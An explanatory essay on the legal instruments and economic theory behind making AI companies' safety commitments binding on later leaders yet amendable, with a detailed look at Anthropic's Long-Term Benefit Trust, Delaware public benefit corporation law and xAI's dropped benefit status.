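# Binding the future leaders of AI companies to safety commitments that can still be amended

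## What makes a safety commitment binding on a company's later leaders?

Companies that develop advanced AI have publicly promised, for example, to test new models for dangerous capabilities or to hold back a model until adequate safeguards exist. A safety commitment is a stated promise of this kind, to do something or refrain from it in order to limit harm from a company's systems. The people who make these commitments eventually leave, and the directors, executives and owners who succeed them may face different competitors and hold different views. Whether these successors must keep a commitment depends largely on the document that contains it, because each kind of document has its own rules about who may change it and who may go to court over it. Lawyers call a rule entrenched when it is harder to change than an ordinary decision, for instance because the change needs a larger majority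 or an outsider's consent.

Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware corporations. In a Delaware corporation, stockholders elect a board of directors, which chooses and oversees the chief executive, who runs the company. In its 2023 account of its governance, Anthropic stressed that only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors. So a company can make a promise for the public's benefit that no member of the public has the right to sue over.

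### The instruments, from weakest to strongest

| Instrument | Who can change it, and by what vote | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement | Management, without a vote | Nobody directly, though regulators may act if it misleads |
| Internal policy | Management or the board, by the policy's own procedure | The board, through its power over management |
| Board resolution | The board, by a majority of directors at a meeting | The board |
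| Bylaw | Stockholders by majority vote, and usually the board as well | Stockholders |
| Certificate of incorporation | The board, then a majority of all voting power, plus any class vote or larger majority | Stockholders |
| Contract | The parties, by agreement | The other party |
| Trust | Whoever the trust agreement names, by the votes it sets | Whoever the trust agreement names |
| Agreement with a public authority | The company and the authority together | The authority |
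| Statute | The legislature | The state, and private parties if the statute lets them sue |

This order is approximate. A contract with a friendly supplier may be easier to escape than a well-drafted certificate, and even an unchangeable rule does little to bind later leaders if nobody can enforce it.

Google's old motto, "Don't Be Evil", is the standard example of a commitment that was only a public statement. Google included it in the prospectus for its 2004 share listing, but it had no legal force (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*). Critics have since accused the company of abandoning it.

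Even serious checks in an internal policy constrain a company's later leaders much less than they constrain a release under the current policy, because the company can revise the document. Anthropic's published Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what safeguards they trigger. According to *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026), the chief executive and a designated officer make the final judgement under this policy on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and Anthropic's outside trust must both approve when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' systems pose the danger anyway.

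A board resolution moves the decision from executives to directors, but in Delaware a later board can rescind it by simple majority. Bylaws, the company's internal rules on meetings, offices and committees, are slightly more binding because stockholders can sue over a breach. But most certificates of incorporation also let the board amend the bylaws, so four directors out of seven can change them. Delaware courts have also resisted bylaws that dictate business decisions instead of procedure, so a rule about model testing is safer in the certificate.

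A contract gives someone outside the company's hierarchy a right to object. Anthropic has one with its own trustees. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who advised Anthropic on the design, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trustees may request information and resources reasonably suited to their purpose, and that the company may refuse on certain grounds, such as the confidentiality of customer data. But the other party to any contract can waive its rights, and a court that finds a breach will often award money instead of ordering the company to perform.

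A public authority differs from other counterparties because it has its own legal powers and is accountable to voters. Fortune (2025) reported that former OpenAI employees and several charities petitioned the attorneys general of California and Delaware to protect OpenAI's charitable purpose. OpenAI later gave California's attorney general written commitments. A statute is more binding because it applies whether or not the company agrees. But legislatures can amend statutes, as Delaware did in 2020 with the one that AI companies use to protect their missions.

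### Amending a Delaware certificate

The certificate of incorporation, or charter, is a Delaware company's founding legal document. It sets the share classes, their voting rights and some of the rules for its own amendment. Under section 242 of Delaware's General Corporation Law, only the board can start an amendment, by adopting a resolution that sets out the new text and declares it advisable. Stockholders then vote, and the amendment passes only if a majority of all outstanding voting power favours it, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. If the change would damage the rights of one class of shares, a majority of that class must also approve it. For example, Coursera, an online education company, certified in its *Amended and Restated Certificate of Incorporation* that both its directors and its stockholders had adopted the text.

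Founders who want more protection can add a clause that requires a supermajority, which is a set share of votes above one half. Under Delaware law, amending that clause requires the same supermajority.

How well a supermajority requirement protects a commitment in a company's certificate of incorporation depends on who holds the votes. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus of 26 October, its seven co-founders were to jointly hold 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters through a single Class F share. Suppose a company's founders cast that percentage of the votes on an amendment. If the certificate requires only a simple majority, the founders and the board can amend it without anyone else. If it requires 75%, the founders need about half of the remaining votes, and if it requires 85%, they need about 70% of them. Once the founders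 have gone and thousands of investors hold the shares, many of whom never vote, 85% may be out of reach even for a change that almost everybody wants.

Anthropic's charter from before the listing had an elaborate clause of this kind. Changing the provisions on its trust required either 85% of the general voting power or separate votes by the founders and different groups of investors, according to the text quoted in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The post interprets another article of the charter as also requiring approval from 75% of the board, but warns that someone without legal training might miss a loophole.

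A certificate can also give one class of shares the sole right to elect a fixed number of directors. Other stockholders ordinarily cannot remove this right by amendment, since the class would vote separately on the change. They may be able to remove it through a merger, because the surviving company can have a different certificate. Careful drafters therefore extend the protection to changes made "by merger, consolidation or otherwise".

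Investors use a class of shares with the right to elect particular directors to secure a board seat or two. Anthropic created such a seat for its later investors in 2023. It also used a special class of shares, the Class T share, to let a trust elect most of its board without giving the trust a right to profits. The trust's control is indirect because it can only elect and remove directors, who oversee the chief executive. It cannot dismiss the chief executive itself, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains.

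### Trusts without beneficiaries

In an ordinary private trust, trustees hold property for particular people, the beneficiaries, who can sue if the trustees misuse it. A purpose trust has no such beneficiaries. Its trustees must use the property for a stated purpose, so someone else needs the power to enforce that duty. Under section 3556 of title 12 of the Delaware Code, the trust agreement can name the people who have this power.

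The parties that can enforce Anthropic's agreement are all insiders or very large investors. Morley and colleagues write that it gives enforcement rights to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. Sharma found that the version filed in October 2026 requires outside investors to hold at least 10% of the relevant voting power continuously for a year and then throughout the litigation. The voting trustees, the company and the holder of the founders' Class F share have separate enforcement rights.

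A trust offers founders continuity. Anthropic chose its trust's first trustees, but serving trustees appoint later ones without a stockholder vote. This doesn't ensure that any particular commitment will last. The trustees' purpose mirrors the company's, which is broad, and two honest sets of trustees could disagree about whether it requires a given safety test. Under the 2023 arrangement, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could also change the trust without the trustees' consent.

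### Public benefit corporations

Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation must seek long-term value for stockholders, and may consider other people's interests only as a means to that end. Since 1 August 2013, founders have been able to choose a public benefit corporation (PBC) instead (Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo, 2020, *Public Benefit Corporations (DE)*). A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of those materially affected by the company's conduct, and one or more specific public benefits named in its certificate of incorporation.

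Anthropic's stated benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good. Even this has changed, as Willison (2026) found by comparing successive certificates. The 2021 version referred to humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement".

The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter leaves enforcement to stockholders alone. To sue over the balancing duty, plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. At the $1.5 trillion valuation expected for Anthropic in Reuters' *Who controls powerful AI?*, 2% would be $30 billion, so the $2 million threshold would apply if the company were listed, and a small investment fund could bring a case. Directors do not owe a duty to members of the public just because those people have an interest in the stated benefit. The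 company must report on its progress at least every two years, but only to stockholders unless its certificate or bylaws require publication.

A plaintiff who clears the threshold must then overcome section 365(b), under which a director satisfies the duty if the decision was informed, the director had no conflict of interest, and the decision was "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's stock does not by itself create a conflict. The section does not rank the three interests or set a minimum weight for any of them.

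The first judicial test came on 29 July 2026, in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*. MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation (PBC) short of cash, had accepted money from two existing lenders on terms that could raise their stake from about 25% to nearly 85%, and other stockholders sued. Directors who sell control of an ordinary corporation must seek the best price reasonably available, a rule named after the 1986 *Revlon* case. The Delaware Court of Chancery held that this duty does not apply to a PBC's directors, and it dismissed the claims under section 365(b) (Greco and Guarnera 2026, *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*).

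The ruling helps directors who want to favour safety, because they may turn down a richer offer or delay a product without breaching a duty to maximise the stockholders' return. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco conclude in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that a disinterested and informed board with a rational purpose should have considerable protection.

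The same protection covers a board that favours commercial interests over safety. If a new board hears the safety team, reads the test results, weighs all three interests and releases the model because a delay would cost too much, it has probably done its duty under the wording of section 365(b). Wachtell Lipton (2026), a law firm, summarises the ruling as meaning that PBC directors "can and must balance", and a board that never considered the public benefit would be open to legal challenge. But this only requires the board to deliberate, and good minutes can go a long way towards showing that it did. The plaintiffs in *Drakes Landing* complained about money and conceded that the directors were independent, so the court did not have to decide what happens when a stockholder complains that safety received too little weight. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that the PBC form permits directors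 to weigh the public interest but does not make them accountable to the public.

A company can also stop being a PBC, and this has been easier since 2020. Section 363 of Delaware's original PBC act required a vote of two-thirds of a PBC's outstanding voting stock to delete or alter its stated benefit. The section was still in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) but was gone by the Code's 2020 edition. The ordinary procedure now applies, which requires a board resolution and a majority of the outstanding voting power. The repeal also made it easier to become a PBC, since conversion had needed a special vote too. Founders who want the old two-thirds rule, or a stricter one, must write it into the certificate of incorporation.

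### xAI's change of status

Elon Musk's AI company xAI shows that a company can give up benefit corporation status with little public notice. It incorporated in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation. Its stated aim was to "create a material positive impact on society and the environment", and Nevada law required it to report publicly on that impact every year, according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*.

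In 2025 CNBC reported that xAI had given up its status as a public benefit corporation (PBC). MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which relays that report, dates the change to May 2024, citing records filed with Nevada's secretary of state. Other coverage gives the day as 9 May. The public evidence consists of press reports about a state filing, but the reports agree with each other. The change was apparently not widely known for a year. On 5 May 2025 Fortune still listed xAI among the AI companies that had chosen the PBC form, and xAI's own lawyers reportedly described it that way in a lawsuit the same month.

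A listed company could not drop the status in secret, because US securities rules require it to tell stockholders what they are voting on and to disclose a charter amendment. In a private company, the few people who control the votes can drop it before anyone outside hears of it.

### One promise in nine documents

Suppose a company's founders promise not to release any model that fails a particular test. After they leave, the next model fails, and the new chief executive wants to release it anyway.

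A later leader can drop a promise that appears only on the company's website by deleting it. She would be wise to do so before a release that would break it, since a company that breaks a promise it still advertises may be accused of misleading customers or investors. If the promise is in an internal policy, she can issue a new version with the same signatures the old one required. To undo a board resolution, she has to persuade a majority of the directors or wait until enough of them have left. Changing a bylaw usually takes the same votes, unless the certificate of incorporation reserves changes to that bylaw to stockholders.

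The certificate is much harder to change. The directors must propose an amendment, and a majority of all outstanding votes must then approve it. If the founders raised that threshold to 75%, holders of slightly more than a quarter of the votes can stop her. Her task is far easier if the founders put only a general aim such as "safe AI" into the PBC purpose, because she then needs no amendment, only a board willing to record that it balanced the three interests and decided in favor of release.

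If the commitment is a contract, a later leader who wants to release a model that fails the company's safety tests can ask the other party to waive the promise, or break it and pay damages. If it is a trust, her options depend on the trustees' powers. When they can only elect directors, she can release the model immediately, and the trustees can respond by replacing directors until a majority is willing to replace her. When the company's certificate requires the trustees' consent to release a failing model, she must obtain it or find an override, meaning a power to change the arrangement without them. If the commitment is an agreement with an attorney general, she must negotiate with an official who can take the company to court, although the next attorney general may be more accommodating. If it is a statute, she can lobby for repeal or accept the penalties for violating it.

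In several of these cases, though, she may not need to amend the promise. If her own staff write the test, she can lower the pass mark. She can also give the model to selected customers and argue that this is not a "release". A clause in the certificate that refers to a test kept in an internal policy is only as hard to change as the policy. The founders could prevent this by writing the test into the certificate. But a test designed for one year's models may measure nothing useful three years later, and the engineers would then need a stockholder vote to replace it.

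## Why bind successors at all, and why let them amend the commitment?

Successors may drop a safety test as soon as it becomes expensive, but founders who entrench the test risk binding them to a mistake. Economists and constitutional theorists have studied this tradeoff for decades, mostly for central banks and national constitutions, and much of their reasoning also applies to companies.

### Time inconsistency

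One reason to bind successors is that they may care less about safety than the founders did. Another applies even if they care just as much. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a policymaker who always does what is best in the current situation can get worse results than one who follows a fixed rule, even when everybody agrees on the goal and the policymaker understands the effects of every action. This happens because other people act on what they expect the policymaker to do later. Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it was best when someone made it but stops being best once others have acted on it.

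In one of their examples, it would be best if nobody built houses on a flood plain, but once houses exist, the government should protect them with dams and levees. People would stay away if they believed the government would never build the dams. But they know that protecting the houses will make sense once they are built, so they build them, and the government then builds the dams. Patents raise the same problem. Once an invention exists, the public would gain most if everybody could copy it, but a government known for cancelling patents would get fewer inventions.

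The paper's two-period version shows where the loss comes from. People make a decision x₁ in the first period and x₂ in the second, the policymaker chooses π₁ and then π₂, and society's welfare S depends on all four. By the second period x₁ is in the past, so the policymaker ignores it when choosing π₂. The best plan made at the start would have taken one more term into account:

(∂x₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)]

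Choosing what is best at each moment does not give the best result overall if the policy people expect in the second period affects what they do in the first, and that behaviour has a net effect on welfare, counting both its direct effect and its effect through later decisions.

This closed a gap in the case for rules. Until 1977, as Fischer (1988) recalled, discretion seemed at least as good as any rule, since a policymaker with discretion could always choose to do what a good rule would require. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stressed that the problem arises even in a society of identical households, where no conflicting interests could explain it. According to the background paper for the authors' Nobel Prize (2004), it affects many policy decisions, including those on taxes and monetary policy.

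A safety commitment can have the same weakness. Suppose a company promises to hold back any model that fails a certain test. Researchers join because of the promise, a rival slows down because it expects the company to do the same, and a legislature decides it can wait. Then a model fails. The chief executive, considering only the effects of a release from that day on, may correctly conclude that releasing it is best. But anyone who could foresee this would have ignored the promise from the start. This argument for binding successors works only to the extent that outsiders rely on the commitment. If nobody does, the case for entrenching it has to rest on the fear that successors will have worse aims or judgement.

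Leadership turnover makes a promise less credible. *An Investigation of the Gains from Commitment in Monetary Policy* (Schaumburg and Tambalotti, 2000) models a central bank that makes the best possible plan and then abandons it with a fixed probability, which the public knows. One can think of each abandonment as the arrival of a new governor who does not feel bound by the last one's promises. The bank becomes less credible as this probability rises. A founder who has always kept her word has the same problem if everyone expects her to retire soon.

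Being unable to commit can do substantial harm, at least for central banks. In *Monetary Policy without Commitment*, Afrouzi, Halac and colleagues model a central bank and find that welfare is much lower when the bank cannot commit than when it targets inflation. AI companies' promises have too short a history for a similar estimate.

### Binding oneself and binding others

In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the philosopher Jon Elster illustrated the case for commitment with the story of Ulysses, who wants to hear the Sirens sing but knows that the song will make him steer towards them, so he has his crew tie him to the mast. Elster called this self-binding, which means that a person removes some of his own future options because he expects to choose badly. A constitution seems to do the same for a country when a calm majority limits what a later, angry majority can do.

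Elster later doubted the comparison, arguing in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) that people who write constitutions mostly bind others, such as their political opponents and later generations. They also tend to write in turbulent times, when they may be no calmer than their successors. And Ulysses had told his crew to untie him once the ship was past the danger, but few constitutions provide for such a release.

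A commitment made by an AI company's founders can also bind the people who run the company after them. A later chief executive might reasonably ask why the founders' judgement should outrank hers, when she knows things about the technology that they could not have known. One answer is that, unlike someone born under a constitution, she knew the terms and chose to take the job. But that does not justify keeping the terms if they have become harmful to people outside the company.

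In a September 1789 letter to James Madison, Thomas Jefferson asked whether one generation has a right to bind another. He thought he could prove that it does not, because "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". Usufruct is a right to use property and enjoy what it produces without damaging it. Jefferson put the length of a generation at nineteen years and proposed that Americans rewrite all their laws, and even their constitutions, that often, according to a Coursera course on the letter. Madison found this impractical. He also replied that the living owe a debt to the dead for improvements that benefit them, such as the Constitution, according to the Federalist Society's *The Earth Belongs to the Living*.

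Jefferson's principle still gives some support to safety commitments. Someone with a usufruct, the right to use another's property, may not ruin that property, because others will need it afterwards. This reasoning justifies a commitment that protects later generations' freedom by preventing irreversible harm, but not one that merely preserves the founders' favourite test.

Permanent rules may not last, which is also a practical argument against them. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton studied constitutions written since 1789 and found a median lifespan of nineteen years, the same as Jefferson's figure. Constitutions that were easier to amend tended to last longer. A plausible explanation is that people who cannot fix one clause eventually replace the whole document. This is a correlation across very different countries, and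 the United States is an exception, with a constitution that is both very old and very hard to amend. But a company's owners can also replace a whole structure when they cannot change part of it, for instance through a merger.

### Models of the trade-off

In *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992), Susanne Lohmann considers a government that appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does. This lowers average inflation, but the banker responds badly to shocks to the economy. Lohmann proposes letting the government dismiss the banker, but only by accepting a loss. In an extreme shock, the banker gives way because the government would otherwise accept that loss. An override can therefore have a large effect on decisions even if nobody ever uses it.

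An oversight body that stockholders could override only with difficulty would probably behave in a similar way. It could stand firm on small matters but would tend to yield when the stockholders wanted something badly enough. This is useful in Lohmann's model because the government only cares that much about getting its way when the economy has suffered an extreme shock. But stockholders may care just as much because a product would be extremely profitable.

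Founders can forbid some later choices and leave the rest free, instead of putting a price on a later decision. In *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) worked out which choices to forbid. They imagine a person who will later divide a fixed sum between spending and saving. By then she will know how urgent her needs are, which nobody else can verify, but she will also be tempted to overspend. Her earlier self values the result at θU(c) + W(k), where c is spending, k is savings, U and W are the satisfaction each gives, and θ is the urgency of her needs. Her later self values it at θU(c) + βW(k), where β is 1 if she feels no temptation and lower the more she is tempted.

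When needs can take only two levels, the earlier self should allow no choice if β, the fraction of their proper weight that the later self gives savings, is below the ratio of the low level to the high one. If urgent needs are 25% stronger than ordinary ones, that ratio is 0.8. If the later self then gives savings less than 80% of their proper weight, the harm from her overspending outweighs the benefit of her better information. With weaker temptation, some freedom is worthwhile, and if the temptation is slight enough, the earlier self can get exactly the result she wants.

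When needs vary continuously, the best arrangement always includes a minimum level of savings. Some levels of spending are so high that no real need could justify them, so wanting to spend that much only shows temptation. The stronger the temptation, the higher the minimum should be. If F is the cumulative distribution of needs and f is its density, a minimum is the only restriction needed when F(θ) + (1 − β)θf(θ) never falls as θ rises to the point where the minimum starts to bind. Amador and colleagues apply the same reasoning to governments that know more than citizens about the value of public services but are too inclined to spend, and find that the best fiscal constitution always limits their spending.

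This suggests that founders should entrench minimum requirements that no plausible change in the facts would justify breaking. A duty to test every model for dangerous capabilities before release might qualify, and people who understand the current models could still choose the tests. It would be better still if an outsider could verify the facts. If someone else could observe how urgent the person's needs were, a contract could adjust her spending limit to match, and she would no longer have to choose between commitment and flexibility.

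Both models assume that the restrictions stay in place. In *Choosing How to Choose*, Barbera and Jackson (2000) ask which voting rules would survive a vote on the rules themselves. They define a constitution by the number of votes needed for an ordinary decision and the number needed to change that threshold. Voters know how likely they are to favour change, but do not yet know which side they will take on future questions. A constitution is self-stable if no alternative to its ordinary voting rule can win enough votes to replace it.

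Majority rule that can be changed only by unanimous consent is self-stable in every society considered. Majority rule that can be changed by a two-thirds vote is more familiar, but it may not be self-stable. In one example, five of sixteen voters almost always oppose change and eleven almost always favour it. The eleven want to let less than a majority approve ordinary decisions, and they have just over two-thirds of the votes, so they can change the rule.

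A strict rule is less secure if it is easy to amend. California used to require a two-thirds vote to approve school bonds, but a simple majority of voters could change this requirement. In 2000, voters lowered it to 55% through a proposition that passed with 53.4% of the vote.

Barbera and Jackson do not claim that the constitutions that survive are better than the others. Their model gives each voter one vote and keeps the group of voters fixed, but in a company a single share can carry half the votes, and trading changes who votes. An amendment rule that was stable among the founders and their first investors may not be stable among people who buy shares later.

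### A worked example

Either temptation or new facts could lead a new leader to drop a safety commitment that her predecessors made. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 0.7 probability that the commitment is still right, in which case dropping it would gain her 3 but leave society worse off by 10, even after counting her gain. There is a 0.3 probability that the facts have changed, in which case keeping it would leave society worse off by 8, and she would feel that whole loss herself. Only she knows which is the case. Outsiders often lack this knowledge in practice too. In 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, outsiders could not tell from the decision alone whether the facts had changed or the temptation had grown.

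If a leader can amend the commitment freely, she drops it whether it is right or wrong, and the expected loss to society is 0.7 × 10 = 7. If nobody can amend it, the expected loss is 0.3 × 8 = 2.4. Suppose amending it takes time and effort that the leader values at 5, which is also a loss to society. She will not give up 5 to gain 3, so she keeps the commitment when it is right. She will give up 5 to avoid losing 8, so she drops it when it is wrong, and the expected loss falls to 0.3 × 5 = 1.5. She would make the same choices if the effort were worth anything between 3 and 8. The expected loss is smallest, at about 0.9, when the effort is worth just above 3.

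If the leader's gain from dropping a good commitment rises to 12, as might happen when a very profitable model is ready for release, the cost of amending must be above 12 to stop her. But any cost above 8 also stops her from dropping a bad commitment, so no cost can block the bad change and allow the good one. A cost between 8 and 12 is the worst choice, because she then makes only harmful amendments.

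| Arrangement | Expected loss if the leader gains 3 | Expected loss if the leader gains 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders amend freely | 7 | 7 |
| Nobody can amend | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Amendment costs 5 | 1.5 | 12 |
| Amendment costs 10 | 2.4 | 16.4 |
| Independent judge who errs 10% of the time | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Judge who approves everything | 7 | 7 |

An independent judge can do better because her decision does not depend on how much the leader stands to gain. Suppose the leader always asks for permission and the judge is wrong 10% of the time. She approves a bad change with probability 0.07, for a loss of 10, and refuses a good one with probability 0.03, for a loss of 8. The expected loss is 0.7 + 0.24 = 0.94.

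This assumes that the review adds nothing to the expected loss and that the judge errs equally often in both directions. In this example, a judge who leaned towards refusal would do better. If she approved 5% of bad changes and refused 20% of good ones, the expected loss would be 0.83. If she erred more than about a quarter of the time in both directions, it would be better to let nobody amend the commitment.

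The most serious danger is capture, in which the judge comes to serve the leader instead of the purpose she was appointed for. A captured judge who approves everything gives the same result as free amendment, a loss of 7. Even a one-in-four chance of capture raises the expected loss to about 2.46, slightly worse than a commitment nobody can change. Capture is most likely when it matters most, because a leader who stands to gain 12 has more reason to influence the judge than one who stands to gain 3.

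The results also depend on the leader feeling the full loss of 8 from an outdated commitment. If she felt only half of it, she would not give up 5 to remove the commitment, and the burdensome amendment procedure would do no better than a ban. The results depend, too, on the chance that the commitment is still right. Once that chance falls below 4 in 9, free amendment beats permanence. If the chance is 70% after one year and shrinks by the same proportion each year, this happens in the third year.

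### Choosing an amendment procedure

Founders usually make amendment harder by requiring a supermajority. Unlike the fee in the example, this barely hinders a leader who controls enough votes and may block one who doesn't, however much that leader would pay. Founders therefore have to guess who will hold the shares years later. They can also let the threshold change over time. Anthropic, for example, required a larger vote to change its trust as the trust gained power. Under Delaware law, changing the threshold requires the same supermajority, so a simple majority cannot repeal it the way one did in California.

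A delay between adopting an amendment and putting it into effect is useful when the temptation to amend is brief. Kydland and Prescott suggested delaying changes to economic rules for this reason. A rival's upcoming product launch may tempt a leader to drop a test, but the launch will be over a year later, while a test that has stopped working will still be broken. In the example, suppose a delay cuts the leader's gain from 12 to 2, but society bears 2 of the 8 while it waits. An amendment cost of 3 would then once again deter bad changes and allow good ones, and the expected loss would be 1.5. Founders can apply the delay only to changes that weaken a commitment, so that leaders can strengthen it immediately. Someone must then decide which changes weaken it, which is not always obvious when one test replaces another.

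When the temptation is large and lasting, neither a fee nor a delay will help much, and the strongest option is to require an outsider's consent. The outsider needs enough expertise to make few errors, and enough independence that the leader cannot choose, pay or dismiss her at will. It makes sense to require her consent only for the few commitments where a wrongful change would do serious harm, partly because an outsider who must approve every minor revision will either slow the company down or stop reading carefully.

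Requiring a leader to give reasons for amending a commitment adds little work and helps outsiders judge the change. The requirement works best if she has to say which facts have changed and give evidence that others can check. If she claims that a test no longer predicts dangerous behaviour, for example, she can publish the results that led her to think so. The requirement alone will not stop a determined leader, who can nearly always find a respectable reason for doing what she wants.

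A sunset ends a commitment on a set date unless someone renews it. This meets Jefferson's objection, because the people in charge at the time must choose the commitment for themselves. But a leader who wants to be rid of the commitment only has to wait, and employees and rivals who know the date will stop relying on the commitment well before then. A safer version is a compulsory review on a fixed date, with the commitment staying in force until someone with the power to amend it decides otherwise. For AI, the interval between reviews would have to be far shorter than Jefferson's nineteen years.

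## How does Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust control the board?

Founders can let outsiders guard a safety commitment by giving them a veto over changes to it. Anthropic mostly took a less direct approach, letting the outside trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust choose most of the directors, who oversee the chief executive.

### The Trust's purpose and its share

Anthropic gave an economic argument for the Trust when announcing it in 2023. Customers, workers and suppliers can negotiate terms that reflect the costs a company imposes on them, but the general public cannot, because it has no contract with the company. Economists call such costs to third parties externalities. Anthropic thought AI might create externalities of unprecedented size, from national security risks to threats to humanity as a whole. Since only stockholders can elect and remove directors, the company created what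 it called "a different kind of stockholder", with votes but no interest in profits.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC), so its directors must weigh the interests of its stockholders, the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose. The trustees must use their powers to ensure that the company balances these three responsibly. Anthropic wanted the trustees to deal with extreme events and long-range questions, and did not expect them to intervene in daily decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. For example, they could make sure that the company's leaders had an incentive to evaluate future models for catastrophic risks, even if this let a rival reach the market first.

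The purpose is so broad that trustees who focused on sound management could also claim to be fulfilling it. After a detailed reading of the 2026 prospectus, the blogger thezvi concluded that the Trust still looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

Anthropic's investment documents from 2021 provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would elect its first director in 2023. In the meantime, the company and its legal advisers looked for weaknesses in the design and replaced the committee with a trust. In 2023 Anthropic amended its certificate of incorporation to create Class T stock, which only the Trust may hold. This stock lets the trustees elect and remove a set number of directors without the other stockholders' consent.

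The right to remove directors matters as much as the right to elect them. If the trustees could not remove a director, that director might feel some loyalty to them but could safely ignore their concerns.

### How the Trust reached a majority

Under the 2023 plan, the number of directors the Trust could elect would grow as Anthropic passed certain dates and fundraising milestones, reaching a majority of the board within four years. Anthropic said it chose a gradual start because it wanted time to correct the design of what it called an experiment. It also thought that a young company often works best when few people have a say in its decisions, and that a company needs more checks as it matures and affects society more.

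At the end of 2023, the Trust could fill one of the board's five seats. It was due to fill three once the phase-in was complete, a company spokesperson said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*.

The Trust took time to fill the seats it had the right to fill. Its first director, the software executive Jay Kreps, joined in May 2024, although the 2021 plan had set the first election for 2023. Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, followed a year later, according to Advanced Television's *Netflix's Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025). Anthropic did not announce that the Trust's directors formed a majority until April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan of the drug company Novartis joined the board. This met the four-year deadline, but for almost three years after the Class T stock was created, the stockholders' directors could have outvoted the Trust's.

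The Trust's majority on the board was also narrow. Kreps left the board on 22 May 2026, after which, by one outside count, the Trust and the stockholders had each chosen three of the remaining directors. Neither side can pass a resolution alone on an evenly split board, so trustees who are slow to fill a vacancy lose their majority until they fill it.

By October 2026 the Trust had the right to fill four of seven board seats, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article.

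### What the trustees cannot do

The trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive or any other employee, as the spokesperson told TheWrap in 2023, and the 2026 prospectus did not change this. They also do not run the company or set its strategy in place of the board, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an account of the final prospectus.

If the trustees believe that the chief executive is about to release a dangerous model, they can tell the directors they elected why they are worried, but those directors must judge the three interests for themselves. Directors are also allowed to own Anthropic shares, as Hastings does, although trustees are not.

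If all seven directors vote, four can stop the release or dismiss the chief executive. The trustees therefore need all four of their directors to agree, or help from one of the other three. The trustees can replace one of their directors who refuses, but they must first find somebody suitable who is willing to serve, and the new director must study the case before voting. This takes much longer than releasing a model, so the Trust is better suited to changing the company's general direction than to stopping a particular release at the last moment.

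One of the four seats may also be harder to fill. thezvi calls it "trickier", and the trustees reportedly need the consent of the board's nominating committee to fill it. Reuters reported that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, sits on that committee. If the committee refused the trustees' candidate, the trustees could count on at most three directors of their own choosing out of seven, which is not a majority.

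Nasdaq, where Anthropic listed, normally requires independent directors to handle nominations. It exempts controlled companies, in which one holder or group has more than half of the voting power in electing directors. Accounts differ on why Anthropic qualifies. Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a lawyer's newsletter, links the status to the founders' share. Reuters attributes it to the Trust's power to elect most of the board, as does UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, which relays a CNBC report. If they are right, the power Anthropic gave to outsiders also allows one of its top executives to help choose directors.

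People disagree about whether the Trust could cause a crisis like the one at OpenAI, whose board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, only for him to return five days later. When Anthropic's investors and clients asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there, he said it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic about the Trust's design, told TheWrap that it could.

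Hadfield's answer fits the formal powers better than Israel's. Anthropic's directors owe stockholders duties that OpenAI's directors did not, so they have more reason to consider what a sudden dismissal would cost investors. But a majority of the board can still dismiss the chief executive. When Israel gave his answer, the Trust could elect only one director. It has since gained the right to elect four.

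### What the trustees hear and advise on

Trustees can only use their power well if they know what the company is doing. The Class T stock came with "protective provisions", which Anthropic described only as a right to notice of actions that could significantly alter the company or its business. Investors usually use the term for a right to veto certain actions. With enough notice, the trustees could object or replace directors before the company acted. Their agreement with the company also lets them ask for information, as Morley and colleagues explained, though the company may refuse some requests.

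On 22 October 2026, Bilanz described a stronger power, to block important decisions. Anthropic had not disclosed the terms of this power at the time. The terms may have changed since 2023, or the article may have been referring to cases in which Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires the Trust's approval. If the article meant this approval, later leaders could remove the veto by rewriting the policy.

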